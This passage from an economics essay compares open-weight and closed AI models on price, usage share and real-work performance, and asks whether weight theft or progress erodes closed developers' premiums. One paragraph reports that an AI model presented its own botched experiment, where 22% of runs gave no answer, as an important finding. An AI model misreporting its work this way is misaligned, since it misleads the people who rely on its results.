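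Nvidia sells chips, so its share price mainly reflected fears that developers would need fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose prices R1 threatened more directly, were not publicly traded. Among listed companies with their own models, Alphabet fell about 4% and Microsoft about 2%, while Meta, which was giving its models away, rose about 2%. This fits the idea that a cheap substitute hurts firms that sell models and helps firms that use them, but one day of share price moves at three companies is not much evidence.

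Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the next day, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $12 for the older o1-mini. OpenAI had already said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so the release may not have been a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI cut the price of the larger o3 by 80% in June, when it also faced new models from Google and Anthropic.

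### Who switches to open models

Customers did not quickly leave closed models after R1's release. According to Nagle and Yue, DeepSeek's models earned about $76,000 on OpenRouter in one week of September 2025, while Anthropic's earned $2.7 million. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance at roughly a sixth of the price, yet earned only 4% of revenue between May and September. Open models were catching up faster, however. On a test of PhD-level science, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one in early 2024, and 13 weeks in early 2025.

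Prices within each family of models mostly held steady over those five months, although under the simplest version of the theory closed developers should have had to cut them. Nagle and Yue found many customers using a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the benchmarks. They estimated that customers across the whole market could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching.

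Nagle and Yue name several possible reasons, including switching costs, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't tell from their data how much each one matters. Switching costs seem unlikely to explain everything, because the marketplace is built to make switching easy, though customers may still have to rewrite and retest their instructions. Some customers may also have known that the closed model did their job better, whatever its benchmark scores.

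Usage has since shifted sharply toward open-weight models, which handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November 2026 (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*). Other companies that pass requests to many models have seen the same trend, including the web-hosting company Vercel (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026) and the data company Databricks, among its business customers (Blake, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, 2026).

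| Service | Period | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | About 21% |
| OpenRouter | Week of 1 December 2025 | 31% |
| OpenRouter | Week of 23 November 2026 | 78% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% |

Spending shifted much less, and closed models still took nearly three-quarters of it on OpenRouter. If that share also applies to late November, customers paid about ten times as much for a closed token as for an open one, a wider gap than in 2025. Total spending grew 8.4-fold between early January and late November, so spending on closed models must have grown at least sixfold. Closed developers seem to have accepted losing cheap, high-volume work and kept prices high for customers who still wanted their models. Larkfield did the same in the earlier example when it charged $22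 and let 60 of its 100 clients go.

OpenRouter's average price could therefore have fallen a long way even if no model developer had changed its prices, so the 84% fall does not measure how much premiums shrank. 凤凰网科技 reports that reuse of stored input accounted for 33% of the fall, a move to cheaper open-weight models for 28%, and a larger share of input tokens for 16%. AI agents drove much of this because they send the same files and instructions back to the model at every step.

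### Equal scores and unequal work

How close a substitute is depends on how well it does the buyer's own work, and benchmark scores can mislead buyers about that. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch's staff gave both models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements and Fable 5.2 met 17 percentage points more. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee.

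Suppose an employee has to fix the model's errors, at $2 for each missing percentage point. Repairs would cost $36 per task with Fable 5.2 and $70 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The $34 difference is more than the cost of running the most expensive model in the office test, so a buyer could sensibly pay much more for a model that scores no higher on the index.

Some of the errors are also hard to spot. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment with too small a token limit, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

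The 17-point gap calls for some caution, because Epoch uses few tasks and its own standards. The October round had 11 tasks, and the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tied at 65%. Another test of professional work reverses the November order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although that model did badly at software engineering. The paper also notes that many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. Together, the two tests suggest that which model is better depends heavily on the job.

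The gap between the leaders and other models can be even larger. In simulated nine-hour workdays, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The time open models take to catch up also varies. In cybersecurity, the best open model matches closed models from six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

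These results matter more for imitations than for exact copies, because an imitation of Larkfield's handler could match its benchmark scores and still mishandle real claims. *What comes next with open models*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the closed models' recent gains don't appear in public benchmarks. It adds that agents learn largely from complex practice environments, which developers can hide more easily than answers.

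### Demand for custom workers

Many firms now adapt open models to their own work, much as Larkfield did. Fireworks (2026) announced in July that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, five times the level a year earlier. It said that 95% of the tokens it served came from models specialised for a particular use.

One of its customers, Cresta, runs contact-centre conversations on a single base model with thousands of adapters. Bordeaux (2026), in *Fireworks AI*, says Cresta reported costs up to 100 times lower than GPT-4's on some of this work, though GPT-4 is now a very old model to compare against.

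Fireworks' revenue grew fivefold while its daily tokens nearly tripled, so it earned almost twice as much per token, even as average prices elsewhere fell. Part of the increase may come from training services and reserved chips. The figures come from the company's own funding announcement, but they are good evidence that firms will pay to have a model fitted to their work. They do not show that the resulting workers earn a premium, because Fireworks' revenue is a cost to the firms that own those workers, and a customer may only want to do a routine job more cheaply.

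### Would theft or progress end the premium first?

Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. The same should be true of a stolen copy. The best support comes from open models that several companies host. In 2025, 16 hosts offered DeepSeek's V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Nagle and Yue found that prices for the same open model varied little between hosts, compared with the price gap between open and closed models. The hosts run identical weights, as a thief would, and evidently can't charge much extra for better service. Prices can still stay above running cost. Bordeaux puts Fireworks' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its service, at about 50% in July 2025.

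Others think progress matters more. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. Interconnects expects the leading laboratories to become an oligopoly selling something very hard to replicate, while many firms share the income from open models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. It concludes that a company would struggle to keep an advantage unless it kept improving its models or offered better services.

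On either view, the premium on an unchanged model mostly disappears within a year or so. The two views differ on how much sooner a theft would end it. If thieves published a leading model's weights soon after its launch, hosts willing to sell the model would quickly compete away most of the premium, as the experience of V3 suggests. A single thief selling a claims handler in secret would probably do less damage than Larkfield's next strong competitor, because insurers also pay for support and weather data and need a supplier they can trust.

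Better data could settle some of this. The most useful would be contract prices before and after a known leak, for the leaked worker and for similar workers that did not leak. If the leaked worker's price fell by 60% in three months and the others fell by 47%, the leaked worker would sell for 40% of its original price and the others for 53%, so the leak would account for a further cut of about a quarter. List prices would not be enough, because large customers negotiate discounts. Researchers would also need to know which customers left and what they switched to.

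A marketplace could use an open-weight model to measure directly how much customers value trust in the developer. It could offer some customers the developer's own service and others an independent host's, with the same weights, speed and support, and vary the price difference at random. The most extra that customers would pay for the developer's service is roughly what the developer's name is worth to them. This is also roughly the part of the premium that a thief with a perfect copy could not take.
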